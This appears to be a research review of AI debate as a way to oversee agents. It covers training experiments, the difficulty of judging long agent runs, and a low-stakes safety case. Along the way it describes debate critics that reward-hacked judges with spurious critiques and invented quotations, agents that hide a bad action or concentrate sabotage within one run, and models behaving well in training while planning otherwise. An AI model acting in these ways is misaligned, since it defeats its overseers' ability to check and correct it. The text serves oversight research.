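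Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important problems fall into two groups. Proof-checking software would handle claims that depend on every step, as in mathematics, and debate would handle claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Barnes was interested in a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would easily find any flaw in an argument. A judge could then trust some long arguments that depend on every step, such as the proof of a primality test.

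Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or her context. This no longer holds if Alice is a very different or stronger model, and she may then navigate arguments that Bob cannot defend against. He said the protocol needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" invariant.

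### Training it on reading questions

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the two roles. The questions were multiple-choice and came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. Larger commercial models judged the leaves. Following the theory, Guan and Hou updated Bob in every training step and Alice in every fifth.

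Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. In the 1-billion-parameter run, Bob's accuracy on subclaims fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from that of her starting model. The larger models did no better, with Bob's errors still fluctuating heavily and Alice's reward hovering near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob answered close to 50% at every level even though he had access to the passage.

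Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the protocol. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what models learn through gradient-based training, and say that small scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment cannot clearly separate these two explanations, because the models were small and could not split claims sensibly. They also trained Bob directly on the leaf judge's labels for the subclaims, whereas the theorem uses zero-sum scoring. They did not test obfuscation, since the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws.

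Other work bears on whether debaters can learn to behave as the theory requires. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a two-player debate with an AI judge kept its peak accuracy on held-out questions as training continued, while the accuracy of a single model trained with an AI judge declined. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because stable training required a learning rate four times lower. Training debaters against each other can therefore work in at least some settings.

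Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They point out that earlier theorists analysed the game for a known judge and mostly ignored how debaters would learn what the judge accepts. They construct tasks that debaters can learn with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but cannot learn at all if they oppose each other. They also show that, for any number m greater than 1, there are tasks where a learner needs to make only m mistakes with a perfect judge, but where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to m × k.

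For future experiments, Guan and Hou recommend first making the leaf verdicts reliable, then training Bob on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims, and then training Alice and Bob together. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only after these steps.

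## Why long action sequences are harder to defend

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions in a row, such as running commands, editing files and reading the results. Its *trajectory* is the full record of those actions and of what it observed. To reward an agent through debate, the judge has to decide whether a whole trajectory was safe and correct. There is an argument that this is much harder to defend than a single answer:

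1. The claim that a run was safe and correct is often conjunctive, because one bad action, such as deleting the only backup, can make it false.
2. For almost any action, there is a small chance that it was wrong in a way neither debater can see.
3. These small chances add up as the run gets longer.
4. The agent cannot convince the judge that its opponent would have found a bad action if there had been one.

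If all of this holds, the judge cannot distinguish a safe run from one with a single bad action that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano studied physics questions rather than agents, so this argument is an inference from the conditions they set out in 2020. The closest parallel in the later theory comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who split the transcript of a computation into two halves. The transcript is correct only if both halves are.

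With 1,000 independent steps, 99.9% confidence in each step gives only 37% confidence in the whole run. Confidence of 99.99% per step gives 90%, while 99% per step gives only about 0.004%. Judges in the physics debates often needed 99% confidence about a single leaf.

Steps in a real run are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstood its task will make many related mistakes, while one that understood it may make none. Without independence, 99.9% confidence in each of 1,000 steps is compatible with anything from 0% to 99.9% confidence that the whole run is correct. That confidence is 0% if exactly one step is wrong and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Bob would honestly claim this about an obfuscated run, but he can also claim it dishonestly about a safe one.

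### Counting the debates

Suppose Alice, who defends the run, splits her claim into 4 subclaims and continues for 6 levels, down to 4,096 leaves about single actions. All the leaves are true. If all four subclaims must hold at every split, the stability bound ρ is 4. If any three are enough, Bob has to doubt two of the four to make the parent claim false. When he picks the two at random, each subclaim is wrong half the time, so ρ is 2. The difference grows with every level:

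| | All four must hold | Any three suffice |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 4 | 2 |
| Debates needed for a useful training signal, roughly ρ^6 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed average score, 1/ρ^7 | 1/16,384 | 1/128 |
| Factor by which ρ increases the bound on Bob's size, ρ^14 | about 268 million | 16,384 |

In the conjunctive case, debate does no better than a critic who picks leaves at random. Alice cannot avoid this by grouping the actions differently. If she repeatedly halves the run, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do with a transcript, ρ falls to 2 but the number of levels rises from 6 to 12, and 2^12 is still 4,096.

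The bound on Bob's size grows even faster than the number of debates. It grows as ρ^(2(d+1)) for d levels because the margin η must be smaller than Alice's guaranteed score. With 6 levels, the bound is 16,384 times as large for the conjunctive run as for the other run.

### Whether better rules would help

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 is the best available test of whether the rules are at fault. Their opening example is an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with more than one plausible choice. It also has unstated requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analysing the most surprising one.

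In the worked example, Alice defends one claim from the finished paper, that a statistical assumption is justified, by saying that most published papers support the assumption. As with the drug studies, ρ is about 4 if two thirds of the papers support it, even when there are 99 papers. But if only 50 of the 99 do, a single bad paper among them overturns the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50.

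The protocol handles fragile claims like this by setting a limit on ρ in advance. Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that one of her splits exceeds it. Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and keep every split within the limit. If her answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever strategy she uses.

In the run with 4,096 leaves, an honest Alice whose case is conjunctive loses before anyone looks at an action if the limit is below 4. With a limit of 4 she can make her case, but the theorem guarantees only that one debate in 4,096 will expose a false case. A 95% chance of catching a false case would then take about 12,300 debates, each ending in one verdict. A judge who checked every leaf would need 4,096 verdicts and would miss nothing. If any three subclaims suffice, about 190 debates give the same 95% chance.

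Many real runs probably fall between these cases. Every phase of a project may have to go right, while the evidence for each phase's success is redundant. If claims in the top three levels of the tree need all four of their subclaims to be true, and claims in the bottom three need only three of the four, the chances of picking a false subclaim multiply level by level. One debate in 512 (4^3 × 2^3) would then expose a false case.

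In the research example, a majority of the literature can settle whether one assumption is justified, but the project is sound only if its other important decisions were acceptable too. The claim that the whole project is sound sits above the majority vote in the debate tree, and it may well be conjunctive (true only if all its subclaims are true). The example therefore does not show that a whole project can be defended as easily as one assumption.

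The lower bound from Li and colleagues rules out substantially better protocols, but it assumes that the question at every leaf is different. This may be too pessimistic for agents. An agent that opens 500 files in one folder raises nearly the same question 500 times, and one verdict might cover them all. The bound also assumes that a protocol can get information about human judgement only through verdicts, which is harder to relax. Some classical protocols are more powerful because they use the internal steps of a computation as well as its answers, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for human judgement, because someone would have to "read the code" behind it.

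### What the record of a run leaves out

A trajectory has one clear advantage over the arguments in the physics debates: it already exists in writing. A critic can check the actions one by one, and 4,096 actions is not many for an AI system. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments small enough to check this way.

The record of an agent's actions usually leaves out the full case for why they were right. For example, a log may show that the agent deleted a folder. Whether that was safe depends on whether another program used the folder, whether a backup existed and whether the user would have agreed. Each of these questions may need its own argument, and the debaters then have the same problem as in doubly-efficient debate, which is the work of writing everything out.

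Checking every action also requires very accurate verdicts. If an AI judge wrongly objects to 1% of safe actions, it will object to about 41 actions in a run of 4,096 safe ones. Rejecting a run after any objection would therefore reject almost every honest agent, but ignoring isolated objections would let through a run with one bad action.

Some failures are visible only when several actions are considered together. In the social science example, each subgroup statistic may be calculated correctly, but the fault lies in choosing which one to analyse after seeing them all. A judge who approved each calculation separately would miss this fault.

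The premise that one bad action spoils the run is also weak for many tasks, because the agent can correct its mistakes. For example, it can write a faulty function, see a test fail and fix the function. The earlier mistake no longer matters if the question is whether the final program works. Tests can also make the claim that the program works more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that code reviewers often cannot find a bug directly but can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Several tests together can make it likely that the code behaves as intended, even if no single test is conclusive.

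Formal proof helps in a different way, by reducing the number of steps in doubt. If a judge is 99.9% confident in each of 1,000 steps, and proof-checking software then verifies 900 of them, confidence in the whole rises from 37% to 90%, still treating the steps as independent. However, the proof covers only what someone stated formally. It can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but not that the user wanted the list sorted.

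Neither tests nor proofs can compensate for an irreversible action. If an agent sent customer records to a stranger at step 612, the run was unsafe even if the finished program passes a hundred tests. Evidence that covers every step at once is better for ruling out this kind of harm. For instance, if the agent had no connection to the outside world, the judge does not need to examine each action to know that it sent nothing out. The judge then has to trust one claim about the agent's surroundings instead of thousands about its behaviour.

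### Why the safety case assumes low stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on precautions like this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Here, the system is an agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, which might replace one or two weeks of human work. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

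In the sketch, the debaters argue about each action separately, for example about whether it was the right next step for answering the research question, rather than about the agent's entire run in one debate. The developers retrain the system at regular intervals during use. They check the finished paper more thoroughly. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time.

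Splitting up the run keeps each debate short, but debate training can still guarantee only that mistakes will be rare. Suppose the agent takes 4,096 actions per run and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, for an average of about 4 bad actions. If sabotaging the research takes 20 bad actions, the chance of sabotage in one run is less than one in ten million. If it takes only one, the chance is 98%. The sketch therefore requires a *low-stakes* setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage.

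Mistakes may not be independent if the agent is trying to cause harm. It could keep its average error rate low and concentrate its bad actions in one run. The safety case sketch therefore assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible result and that the errors could form a coordinated plan. Resetting the data centre limits how far such a plan can develop, although the sketch acknowledges that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

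The researchers also acknowledge that debates about single actions can miss errors that are harmful only in combination. For example, a research paper could contain many statements that are technically true but slightly misleading. They were still working on a method for this type of error, and they list what should count as one "action" as an open question.

Two of the four main claims in the safety case fail in a high-stakes setting. The claim that a few mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm is false by definition. The claim that the error rate stays low during use relies on retraining, which comes too late if the first serious mistake has already caused the harm. Developers would need some other assurance that the system was not just behaving well in training while planning to act differently afterwards.

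The sketch suggests debating several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This might keep the error rate under control, but the researchers say it only partly addresses the harm that one remaining error could do. They expect the low-stakes assumption will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still consider the assumption useful, because a carefully confined early system could do alignment research that helps make later ones safe.

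### What experiments have tested

None of the experiments described here has tested debate on long agent runs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, used competition mathematics, but it names summaries of coding agents' trajectories as one of the tasks that need a method like debate. In a summary of the work, the researchers explain that one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which makes quick human judgements impractical. They expect AI judges to take over this job.

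The results on mathematics were encouraging. A model trained with an AI judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out questions. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between using an AI judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the researchers considered it more important that accuracy did not collapse as training went on.

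Without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate and caused accuracy to collapse. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the critics still did not learn to argue honestly. They used bold type and capital letters, insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws, and invented quotations when the judge was weakened. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites concurrent work by another group, also on mathematics, in which critics exploited the judge with spurious critiques while solutions became more accurate.

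The researchers do not mind if the critic lies, since they keep only the model's first answer after training. They worry that a word limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The limit would matter more for a long trajectory, where even describing the context of one action might take more than 150 words. In a separate test, they used the true answers to reward critics. The critics learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge.

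Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated debate training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 short programming, puzzle and formal proof questions, adding a critic usually made the selected answers more accurate. Selecting for stronger critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further. A rebuttal round helped on the programming and puzzle questions but reduced accuracy on the proofs. With one critique and one rebuttal per debate, the method took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns, so the method would need changes to handle deep debates.

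In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge, testing five pairs of models on programming and logic problems without training them. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

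Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, based on five pairs. But it suggests why obfuscated trajectories would be difficult even for a judge who is willing to check. In their successful cases, the critic could give the judge something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails. A critic who knows that a run went wrong, but not at which step, has nothing comparable to offer.
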